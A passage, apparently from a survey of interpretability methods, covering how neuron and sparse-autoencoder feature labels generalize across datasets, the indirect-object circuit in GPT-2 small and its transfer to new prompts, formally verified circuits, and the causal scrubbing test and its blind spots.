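| "asks what a Johnny Cash song means" | 2/10 = 20% | 2/2 = 100% | 2/20 = 10% | 2/2 = 100% |

The label "about a song" is far too broad. It fits all ten active questions, so someone who read only those would accept it, but another 90 questions about songs leave the neuron inactive. Measuring precision shows this without a second dataset. The Johnny Cash label is too narrow, so it has perfect precision but low recall.

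The label "asks what a song means" passes both tests on Quora. A better metric wouldn't reveal a flaw there, because the label is exactly right on that dataset. Only the second dataset shows that it misses half of what activates the neuron. This failure appears as a fall in recall, which reading the top sentences already measures. So this part of the illusion comes from the choice of data, not the metric.

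The label's precision is still 100% on the combined data, so the label is incomplete rather than false. Anyone who sees a question about what a song means can correctly predict that the neuron will be active, but anyone who infers from an active neuron that the text asks about a song will be wrong half the time.

It is unclear how much of the original illusion a precision test would have caught, because Bolukbasi and colleagues don't report how many of the other questions about songs left neuron 221 inactive. If many did, "song meanings" was a poor label even on Quora. Otherwise, the neuron may be polysemantic, with each dataset revealing one of its meanings.

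Oikarinen and colleagues also tested 18 ways of scoring labels. They took a neuron's correct label and made it either too narrow, by removing half of the inputs marked as fitting, or too broad, by marking random extra inputs until the number had doubled. A sensible score should fall in both cases. Across real neurons in vision and language models, recall never fell when the label became too broad, and precision fell only 46% of the time when the label became too narrow. A popular shortcut, which computes a correlation on a mix of random inputs and those that activate the neuron most, fell noticeably only 60% of the time when the label became too broad.

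Five of the measures passed. One is *intersection over union*, the number of inputs that activate the neuron and fit the label divided by the number that do at least one of these. The label "asks what a song means" scores 10/10 on Quora and 10/20 on both datasets together, so even a measure that passed gives the label a perfect score until the second dataset is included.

Recall is popular partly because it takes less work to measure. It requires labelling only the active inputs, whereas precision requires finding the inputs that fit the label, most of which may be inactive. Neither measures the neuron's effect on the network's output, because that requires intervening on the neuron.

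### Features that depend on their training data

Researchers now often label the features, or learned directions, of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. BERT's neurons stayed the same across datasets, and only their apparent meanings changed. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from data, so different data can change the features themselves as well as their apparent meanings.

The features are not very stable even when the data stay the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and found that just 30% of the features were shared.

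Changing the training text seems to affect features more than changing the starting weights. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a forum post, reports that about 55% of features matched when only the starting weights changed, but 6% to 29% matched when the training text changed. The lowest figure came from comparing a collection of simple stories with a broad corpus. These results are for GPT-2 small, an old model, and the matching rule allowed several features to match the same one, so the percentages are not comparable with the 30% for Llama.

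The amount of data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and two other models on different amounts of the same web text, and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as shared if the direction that detects it and the direction that rebuilds it were both close to those of the same reference feature. These are the shares for two types of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B:

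| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference with far fewer than 500 million tokens. As with natural language autoencoders, a good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the individual parts are right. In one pair of features that matched only moderately well, one feature's automatic label was about medical topics and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code.

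Ghosh and colleagues also tried training on activations chosen to be far apart instead of at random. The resulting features had labels that scored better in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. So a set of features can become easier to label while describing the network's usual activations less well.

Choosing training text that suits the model may not avoid these problems. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on text that the models had generated themselves. For Pythia 2.8B, two autoencoders with different starting weights shared 29% of their features when trained on this text, compared with 13% when trained on FLAN, a set of instructions. But in five other models, the model's own text had no consistent advantage over ordinary web text and was usually slightly worse.

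The training text can also determine whether an autoencoder has a feature for a concept. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes an autoencoder for a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. When trained on web text, the autoencoder had no good feature or small set of features for refusing a request, although earlier work had found a direction for refusal. Training the autoencoder on chat data helped.

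The data used to pick a feature can matter even when the set of features is fixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize* (2025) looks for features of Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. Some of the features that did best on one dataset matched a trained probe on certain other datasets, but performance varied greatly. Choosing features with a different dataset for the same task could make results considerably worse.

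Labels lose further information. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 human-labelled features and finds that 82% share their label with at least one other feature. One label, "plural nouns", covers 101 features. Nobody can tell from that label which feature it describes, and common ways of scoring labels don't penalize the duplication. Sharing a label isn't always a mistake, since those 101 features come from 18 layers and several may detect plural nouns. But if they respond to different plural nouns, the label is too broad for each.

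In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) ran an experiment similar to the BERT one on Gemma-3-27B, but compared languages instead of datasets. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. For each of 300 sentences, Karne selected features that were active on both the English version and a Russian paraphrase and had automatic labels describing the content, such as "Olympic athletes". Karne then checked whether those features were also active on other versions of the sentence.

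At layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of reworded English sentences but 30.1% of the Serbian ones. These are failures of precision, because the feature is inactive even though the content is present. The features missed 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic, although the words were identical. At layer 16, the gap between English and Serbian was much smaller (14.8% and 21.0%), and the miss rates for the two scripts were about equal.

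The measured gap between English and Serbian is probably too large, because Karne selected features that were already active on the English and Russian sentences. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts isn't affected, since he didn't use Serbian sentences in either script to select features. He also points out that a more general feature may become active when the expected one doesn't, so the model may still represent the meaning. Even so, someone monitoring the feature labelled "Olympic athletes" would miss some Serbian sentences about them, and couldn't tell this from the label.

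## The circuit for indirect objects, tested on other prompts

An account of many components working together, like a neuron's label, can be right on one dataset and wrong on another. The best-known account of this kind is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which describes how 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small identify who receives something in a sentence. GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 and tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the paper's task to try out new methods, so there is a lot of evidence on what happens when the prompts change.

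### Twenty-six heads and a three-step algorithm

In *indirect object identification*, the model reads a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". (Sutter and colleagues used the same task when they aligned an algorithm with randomly initialized models.) Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 small finds all the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They sort the 26 heads, out of 144 in the model, into seven types:

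| Type of head | Number | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the word after its first mention |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first one and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same by looking at the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, use that record to turn the name movers away from "John" |
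| Name mover | 3 | At the end of the prompt, copy the remaining name to the output |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if researchers disable the name movers |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with *path patching*, an interchange intervention that replaces only what one head sends along one path. The replacement comes from a prompt that differs only in its names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". If the swap lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", that path matters. They measure the preference as the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities.

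This led them first to the name movers, heads that on average put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. To separate them, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. The results roughly follow

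preference for the correct name = 2.31P + 0.99T.

P is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the name signal is right, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 if it points to the other name. With both signals right, the formula gives 3.30 (the measured value was 3.55). If we reverse only the position signal, it gives −1.32 (measured −0.99), so the model prefers "John". The position signal therefore matters more than the name signal, which we could not have learned from the three-step algorithm.

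All of these results come from prompts built on 15 sentence templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", each used with the first two names in both orders. The researchers filled them with 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. On 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the model on this task, probably because there the correct name has to score above every other word, not just the other name.

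To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues disabled every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over prompts that used the same template but three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's average preference for the correct name. Because they averaged within each template, the disabled heads still supplied whatever is constant in that template, such as its grammar. They also left the MLP blocks running, including the later ones, which the model needs to do the task.

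The researchers acknowledged that the score leaves questions open. A simpler circuit of 13 heads came closer to the full model's average logit difference (a gap of 0.1, against 0.46 for their circuit). Disabling the three name movers reduced the preference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. And when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove from both the circuit and the full model, the gap between the two reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original preference.

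### New prompts

Wang and colleagues were the first to change the prompt. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands anything over. Both names now occur twice, so the three-step algorithm discards both and has no name left to output. The model ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the original ones. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

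The algorithm had correctly suggested where the model would do worse, but it doesn't explain why the model still preferred "Mary" on about three-quarters of these prompts. The researchers note that the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis doesn't cover.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They did not move the 26 heads to new prompts. They extracted a new circuit automatically for each kind of prompt, then tried it on the other kinds. Their circuits consist of *edges*, which are connections from one head or MLP block to a later one, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. For each prompt, they estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if an edge carried its value from a corrupted prompt, in which (for this task) a random name replaces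 the second "John". They averaged the estimates over 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They then scored the circuit on 200 other prompts:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline).

Each term is a preference for the right answer, and the baseline is that preference when every edge carries corrupted values. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1.

They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: identifying indirect objects, recalling which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. The variants of the indirect object task are easy to picture:

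| Variant | What changes | GPT-2 small's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | "Mary and John went to the store" | 98.8% |
| Subject first | "John and Mary went to the store" | 99.6% |
| Passive | "John was given drink by" | 94.8% |
| Letters | "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names | 99.8% |
| Filler | An extra clause mentions Mary again | 68.4% |
| Three people | "John and Mary gave a drink to", and the answer is "Sam" | 60.8% |

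A seventh variant mixes the two name orders. (In the passive example Mary is really the giver, but the answer is still the name that occurs once.)

The researchers compared only variants that differ by one kind of change, which gave 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit from the other variant scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than a margin for noise.

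| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, and none of the seven indirect object pairs in GPT-2 small did. Even when a pair failed in only one direction, the loss could be large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, on which the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. Seven pairs failed in both directions: the change from names to letters in each of the three models, three people against filler in Llama, and three pairs involving the eighth box.

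The circuits also differed in their edges. Rai and colleagues measured how much two circuits' edges overlap by intersection over union. The median was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Two random circuits of this size overlap by 0.026, and two circuits extracted from separate halves of the same variant overlap by 0.58. Overlap is therefore almost no help in predicting whether a circuit will transfer one way or both ways, and most of the apparent difference between two circuits can arise from repeating the extraction.

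### One circuit can hold two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues think researchers have missed this variety because the usual procedure averages over a dataset and always returns one circuit. They demonstrated the problem by mixing two unrelated tasks. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for repeated sequences scored −0.47 on indirect objects, worse than the fully corrupted baseline. The circuit for indirect objects scored 0.24 on sequences. A single circuit extracted from an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both.

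The mixed circuit succeeds because it combines edges from both separate circuits. Of its edges, 27% were in both, 39% only in the one for indirect objects, 32% only in the one for sequences, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its score might look for a single mechanism. In tests with a cruder way of scoring edges, two of the nine mixtures did not show the effect.

Their remedy is to represent each prompt by the edges that matter for it, group similar prompts automatically, and then extract one circuit per group. On a GPT-2 small dataset that combined indirect-object and sequence tasks, this produced seven groups, each containing only one task. The method also separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, though the researchers had set the number of groups in advance. In four of those seven pairs, different circuits then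 clearly covered different variants, compared with two when the researchers split the prompts at random. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the sorted groups were not consistently better than random ones. The method is therefore useful for suggesting where mechanisms differ, but its results are weak proof that they do.

### Three explanations for a failed transfer

When a circuit fails on new prompts, the model may be using a different mechanism, or it may be using the same mechanism but the extraction found only part of it. The failure may also be a measurement artifact caused by an unstable score. A faithfulness score doesn't distinguish these explanations, but other evidence can.

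**An unstable score.** The formula for faithfulness divides by the gap between the full model and the baseline, and when that gap is small the result can be almost anything. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, ran into this while looking for *query circuits*, each of which explains the model's answer to a single prompt. On one multiple-choice question, the full model scored −0.04 (the probability of the right option minus the average of the wrong ones), the baseline scored −0.16, and the circuit scored 0.10. The circuit missed the model's score by more than the whole gap, yet its faithfulness was 2.15. They propose a bounded alternative:

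1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − baseline|, 1).

This gives 0 for that question, because it penalizes a circuit for overshooting the model as much as for falling short.

To guard against one source of instability, Rai and colleagues resampled each set of 200 test prompts thousands of times and measured how much the score moved by chance. The median was 5.6 points out of 100, and they excluded a pair whose score moved by about 122. But they held the circuit fixed while resampling, so their margin doesn't include the variation from extracting the circuit again with other prompts. Their rule also ignores overshooting, so instability can hide failures as well as create them. On Qwen, the circuit for prompts with eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, which counted as a successful transfer, but the bounded score would be 0.02.

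To rule out this explanation, researchers should report the gap in the denominator, use a bounded score, and repeat the whole extraction on new prompts.

A circuit can fail because it was extracted or scored poorly. If it fails on the prompt it came from, this must be the reason, since the model can't be using a different mechanism on the same prompt. Wu and Barez found that such failures are common. Circuits of 1,000 edges, each extracted from one indirect object prompt, recovered on average less than half of GPT-2 small's behaviour on that prompt. In one case, a prompt's own circuit failed on it, but circuits from other prompts for the same task succeeded.

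They turned this into a method that extracts circuits from the prompt and from nine paraphrases, then keeps whichever best reproduces the model's answer to the original. On exam questions put to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuits chosen this way scored 0.6 on average with 1.3% of the edges. Without the paraphrases, reaching that score took 51.7% of the edges. The reported score is inflated, because they used the same score to pick the best of ten circuits. To check that the score was meaningful, they disabled gender-related features in the best and worst circuits for 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed gender bias. Disabling the features in the best circuits reduced the bias, measured in logits, more than three times as much as doing so in the worst.

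The full results of Rai and colleagues suggest that poor extraction accounts for some of their failures too. For GPT-2 small, they also extracted circuits by actually replacing each edge's value instead of estimating the effect from gradients. Each cell below gives the borrowed circuit's faithfulness, followed by that of the target's own circuit:

| Circuit from → tested on | Estimated effects | Actual replacement |
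|---|---|---|
| Mixed orders → filler | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.92 |
| Filler → mixed orders | 0.55 / 0.73 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Answer first → passive | 0.49 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 1.02 |
| Passive → answer first | 0.35 / 0.59 | 0.61 / 0.87 |
| Mixed orders → letters | 0.56 / 0.83 | 0.62 / 0.90 |
| Letters → mixed orders | 0.60 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.94 |

The filler circuit fails on ordinary prompts with estimated effects, but not with actual replacement. The passive pair fails in one direction with estimated effects and appears to fail in both with actual replacement, though there is no noise margin for these figures. Only the change to letters has the same pass-or-fail result with both methods.

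With actual replacement, the circuits from answer-first and passive prompts failed on each other, but the circuit from subject-first prompts scored 0.93 on answer-first prompts and 0.97 on passive ones. This makes the passive result look less like a difference in mechanism. The subject-first circuit was extracted from neither kind of prompt, so a mixed dataset can't explain its success. More likely, the other two extractions each missed something. With estimated effects, the subject-first circuit did better on filler, passive and three-person prompts than the circuits extracted from those prompts, and it scored 0.77 on letters, against 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. Even the most persistent failure in GPT-2 small, from names to letters, is therefore much smaller if one starts from a different circuit for names, though circuits for letters still do badly on names.

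In the filler prompts, both names occur twice, so the three-step algorithm gives no answer. Yet a circuit of edges extracted from ordinary prompts reproduces the model's average behaviour on the filler prompts. A circuit can therefore show where a computation happens even on prompts where the account of what it computes fails.

To test whether the model uses different mechanisms for the two kinds of prompt, researchers can disable, in the otherwise intact model, only the parts that one circuit has and the other lacks. If the mechanisms differ, this should damage performance on one kind of prompt but not the other, and disabling the parts found only in the other circuit should do the opposite. This is a better test than looking for a single circuit that works on both kinds of prompt, because the mixed datasets show that such a circuit can contain two mechanisms.

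Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, ran half of this test on transformers they had trained to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, some using one rule and others combining several. When they disabled the components found only in the circuit for a combined proof, accuracy on combined proofs fell, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed mostly intact. Anyone running the test on GPT-2 small would have to watch for backup heads, which could make a necessary component look dispensable.

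Researchers could also check whether the parts do the same job. For letters, that would mean repeating the experiment on the S-inhibition heads' two signals. If reversing the position signal made the model choose "X" instead of "Y", the model would be using the same kind of mechanism, even if some edges had changed.

Comparing lists of components is much less reliable. Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary network with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. The two seemed to share most of their ten highest-scoring attention heads, but many heads had tied scores. When they broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule, the overlap fell sharply. For example, if the same 20 heads tie for ten places in each network, a rule that always takes the first ten on the list will pick the same ten in both, whereas random picks will share about five. When Sheng and Fu compared groups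 of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low throughout and sometimes close to chance. They conclude that a claim about a circuit should specify which circuit it concerns and how researchers extracted it and compared it with others.

### Circuits with a proof

All these tests use samples of prompts. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that a circuit agrees with its network on every input in a continuous region.

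Suppose a network takes a number *x* and outputs 2*x* + *r*, where *r* is *x* − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. The proposed circuit keeps 2*x* and fixes *r* at zero, and we allow errors of up to 0.1. The error is zero at 0, 0.5 and 1, but 0.5 at 1.5. The circuit is *input-robust* on the region from 0 to 1.05, where the error never exceeds 0.05, but not from 0 to 1.5.

*Patching robustness* concerns the values we substitute for the parts outside the circuit. We keep *x* at 0.5, where the network outputs 1, and let *r* take any value it could have for some input in a region. If the region is 0 to 1.05, *r* is at most 0.05 and the circuit passes. If the region is 0 to 1.5, *r* can be 0.5, which changes the output to 1.5, and the circuit fails. Testing all these values addresses the common complaint that substituting zero or an average in circuit tests is arbitrary.

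To certify input robustness, the researchers place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and give the pair to a program called a verifier. The verifier calculates limits on the outputs for the whole region at once instead of trying inputs one at a time. If *x* is between 0 and 1.05, then *x* − 1 is between −1 and 0.05, so *r* is between 0 and 0.05, and the two outputs differ by at most 0.05. For patching robustness, the network and the circuit get separate inputs, and the parts outside the circuit take their values from the network's run. To find a small circuit, the method removes one component at a time and keeps the removal only if the verifier still certifies the result.

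They ran this on image networks from standard verification benchmarks. The components are neurons for MNIST and image filters for the rest.

| Images | Ordinary circuits that were input-robust | Size, ordinary → certified | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 → 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 → 15.8 | 10 minutes |
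| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 → 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 → 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary circuits, which the researchers had checked only on sampled inputs, took less than a second each to find. Most of them failed on some input close to those they had passed on, but adding a few components fixed this. The results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by substituting zeros or averages were robust to the full range of substitutes, compared with all of the certified circuits.

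Such guarantees are a long way off for language models. These circuits have at most a few dozen components, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantee would also need a different kind of region, because it covers small changes to an image's pixels, and no small change turns "John gave" into "John was given". For fixed templates, checking every prompt might be more practical. With one place and one object, 100 names fill the two roles in 9,900 ways, so 15 templates in both name orders give at most 297,000 prompts, which GPT-2 small could easily process. That would show exactly how the circuit behaves on those templates for one choice of substitute values, but it wouldn't test passives or letters.

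A proof that a circuit is faithful also does not show that it is the only faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which six components together compute the second of two binary inputs. One component computes it alone. Two others compute the first input and the XOR of both inputs, and taking the XOR of those two results also gives the second input. Both circuits are correct on every input, and they share no components.

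### Claims from observations and claims from interventions

Joshi and colleagues (2026) ask which claims about a model can be supported by observations and which by interventions. The evidence for the indirect object circuit includes both.

The name movers attend mostly to "Mary", and a name mover raises a name's score more when it attends more to that name. These are observations, which let us predict one measurement from another on similar prompts, but not what the model would do without the heads. For example, four of the backup heads attend to names much as the name movers do, yet they contribute little until someone disables the name movers.

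Path patching is an intervention, and it supports the claim that replacing a certain head's output with its output for unrelated names lowers the average preference for "Mary" on these templates. The claim is limited to that replacement, that average and those templates. Wang and colleagues got noisier results when they used zeros as the replacement. An average over many prompts also doesn't establish that the head mattered for any particular prompt. Wu and Barez tried to address that question by extracting a circuit for each prompt.

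The claim that GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects this way *in general* also requires the assumption that the heads keep their roles on prompts outside the templates. Interventions on more prompts from the same templates can't support that assumption. Rai and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, but they extracted new circuits, so their results don't show what the original 26 heads do when Person X and Person Y replace John and Mary.

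## Scoring an explanation that covers part of a behaviour

Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's average preference for the correct name. A score like that could mean that the explanation is nearly right on every prompt, exactly right on most and wrong on the rest, or wrong in ways that cancel out. Researchers have tried two ways to make such scores easier to interpret. One is to scramble everything the explanation treats as irrelevant, all at once, and measure how much of the network's performance remains. The other is to divide the inputs among several simple algorithms and report both how many inputs the algorithms cover and how well they fit.

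### Scrambling what the hypothesis leaves out

The scrambling test comes from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. A hypothesis in this test has three parts: a graph of the steps the network computes, a simpler graph of steps that a person understands, and a matching that pairs each step in the simple graph with a step in the network. The matching doesn't include a way to turn a concept value into an activation, so the test needs no inverse. It relies on the weaker idea that if two inputs have the same value at a step of the simple graph, the network's activations for those inputs at the matching step should be interchangeable.

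In Redwood's example, the input contains three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A of the network checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D outputs yes if either check succeeds. The third number and part C don't matter under this hypothesis.

If the input is (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. We can replace B's with the one it has on (2, 9, 1), because 9 is also above 3. We can replace C's with the one it has on any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer yes.

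The full procedure works backwards from the output and makes every replacement the hypothesis allows, choosing each one at random from the dataset. It also scrambles the irrelevant inputs to each part, such as the second and third numbers that reach A. A single run can therefore combine many dataset inputs, up to 51 in one of Redwood's experiments.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* explains why the replacements come from real inputs rather than zeros or averages. The method tests the claim that a part carries no relevant information, which differs from the claim that the network would work without it. Suppose a network normally relies on one part but has learned to use a backup when that part outputs zero. Setting the part to zero would make it look unimportant, but giving it a value from the wrong input would damage the answer.

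### Six hypotheses about induction

If a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs", a model can finish the name by finding where "urs" occurred before and repeating the token that followed it, "ley". This is *induction*, which the induction heads in the indirect object circuit perform. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes tests on a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks. Two heads in the second layer seemed to do induction.

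An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position to determine where to attend, then copies a *value* from there. In the standard account of induction, a previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came before it. At the second "urs", an induction head attends to "ley", because the token before it was "urs", and copies it. The hypothesis is therefore that the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the output of the previous-token head, and the value only on the token to be copied.

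The researchers chose the domain before testing the explanation. They listed tokens after which a simple induction rule predicts the next token better, on average, than token-pair frequencies do, and kept only contexts ending in one of those tokens. They did not check whether induction gave the right answer in any particular context.

They measured performance by the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the true next token a lower probability. The ordinary loss was 0.160. When the induction heads received a different, randomly chosen text, it rose to 0.213. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this gap that the scrubbed model recovers:

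fraction recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − ordinary loss).

The first hypothesis recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then revised it several times. The table gives the percentage recovered when they scrubbed only the query, key or value, and when they scrubbed all three together.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
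| Standard account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| All first-layer heads contribute, but with attention patterns taken from another text | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Leave four first-layer heads unscrambled in queries and keys | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Treat three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
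| Add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

Redwood's summary gives the rise from 35% to 86%, and the 89% comes from a further revision in the detailed results. However, some of the people behind the original work on induction heads guessed the standard account's score roughly correctly when the researchers described the experiment to them.

The fourth hypothesis has the highest score but explains less than the two below it, because it allows the four heads to do anything. Three of them attend to every earlier copy of the current token, such as all the occurrences of "Democratic" in a news story. The researchers then split each head's output into what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, and a remainder. When they scrambled the remainder, the overall score fell from 91% to 86%, partly because they also resumed scrambling the previous-token head.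 They preferred this version because it is more specific about what the heads do.

The table also shows that testing an explanation one piece at a time can make the whole look better than it is. In every row, the joint score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. This pattern may not hold elsewhere, but if it held for an explanation with ten parts that each recover 90% alone, the whole explanation would recover only 35%.

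### The effect of the baseline

The fraction of loss recovered also depends on which baseline counts as zero. Redwood's other experiment used a small model that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The baseline was the loss after shuffling the correct answers, which made them unrelated to the model's outputs. The full hypothesis recovered 72%, while versions that left out some of its claims recovered 88% and 84%.

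The appendix notes that shuffling gives a higher loss than an uninformed but sensible guess would, because a confident model's mistakes raise the loss sharply. Only 26% of the sequences were balanced. The scrubbed model that recovered 72% had a loss of 1.22. A model that ignored its input and always gave 26% as the probability of balance would have a loss of 0.57, which is a score of about 87% by the same formula. The hypothesis may still have captured something real, since the scrubbed model kept making confident predictions, but a score of 72% does not mean that it explains nearly three-quarters of what the network has learned.

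The induction scores avoid this problem, because their baseline changes only the induction heads and leaves the rest of the model intact.

### False hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so increases in loss on some inputs can cancel decreases on others. Suppose a network estimates the price of a coffee. Milk costs 0.50 extra, and half the customers take it. The network accounts for the drink and the milk correctly but then adds 0.50, so its error is 0.50 for every customer. To test the false hypothesis that the network ignores the milk, causal scrubbing replaces each customer's milk choice with that of a random customer. On average, a quarter of the errors fall to 0, a quarter rise to 1.00, and the rest stay at 0.50. The average error is still 0.50, so the false hypothesis passes the test.

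To test this, we keep each customer's drink but use another customer's milk choice. Someone whose black coffee costs 3.00 may now get an estimate of 4.00 instead of 3.50, which raises the error by 0.50. Someone whose coffee with milk costs 3.50 may get an estimate of 3.50 instead of 4.00, which lowers it by 0.50. These two changes are equally common, and the other swaps change nothing. The average error is still 0.50, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%.

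Comparing the errors customer by customer would reveal the problem, since their average absolute change is 0.25. Redwood preferred averages because some of a network's behaviour is noise. A test that compared every output would require an explanation of the noise too, even in a network with random weights. This kind of cancellation can't occur if the network's loss is zero, because no swap can lower it.

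Redwood Research describes related failures that can occur when some components work against a behaviour, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. If three components contribute 3, 1 and −1 to an answer, a hypothesis that includes only the first still reproduces the total of 3, because the other two cancel out.

Scrambling can also make a network look better by causing parts of its error to cancel. Suppose the error is the sum of two terms, each 1 or −1, which always have the same sign. The squared error is then always 4. If we draw the two terms from different inputs, they cancel half the time, and the average squared error falls to 2.

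A hypothesis can also pass because it explains nothing. If every step in the simple graph carries the whole input forward, two inputs have the same value at a step only if they are identical. Each input can then be replaced only by itself, so the hypothesis always recovers 100%. This is another form of the identity map from the first section, which is reversible but uninformative. The test does not detect this problem, since the appendix leaves measuring specificity out of scope.

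The interchange interventions used in causal abstraction can detect this. Suppose a network adds x and y, and stores x in one unit and y in another. The hypothesis is that both units store the whole pair, and that the output is the sum of the pair in the first unit. Under this hypothesis, causal scrubbing can only replace a unit's value with one from the same input, so the hypothesis passes. In an interchange intervention, we copy the first unit's value from the run on (5, 7) into the run on (1, 2). The hypothesis predicts 12, but the network outputs 5 + 2 = 7.

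A third kind of test learns an explicit readout for every part and checks each step of the computation separately. None of the three is strictest in every case:

| Flaw in the hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions, comparing outputs | Checking each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part carries the whole input | passes | can fail | can fail |
| It includes a mechanism that never affects the output | can pass | can pass | can fail |
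| It leaves out a second copy of a mechanism | fails | fails | often passes |
| Its errors cancel on average | can pass | can fail | can fail |

Suppose a network stores x twice and outputs the average of the two copies, but the hypothesis includes only the first copy. On ordinary inputs, the output always equals the first copy, so a check of this step alone finds nothing wrong. But if x is 2 and we change the first copy to 10, the hypothesis predicts 10 and the network outputs 6.

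### Dividing the inputs between algorithms

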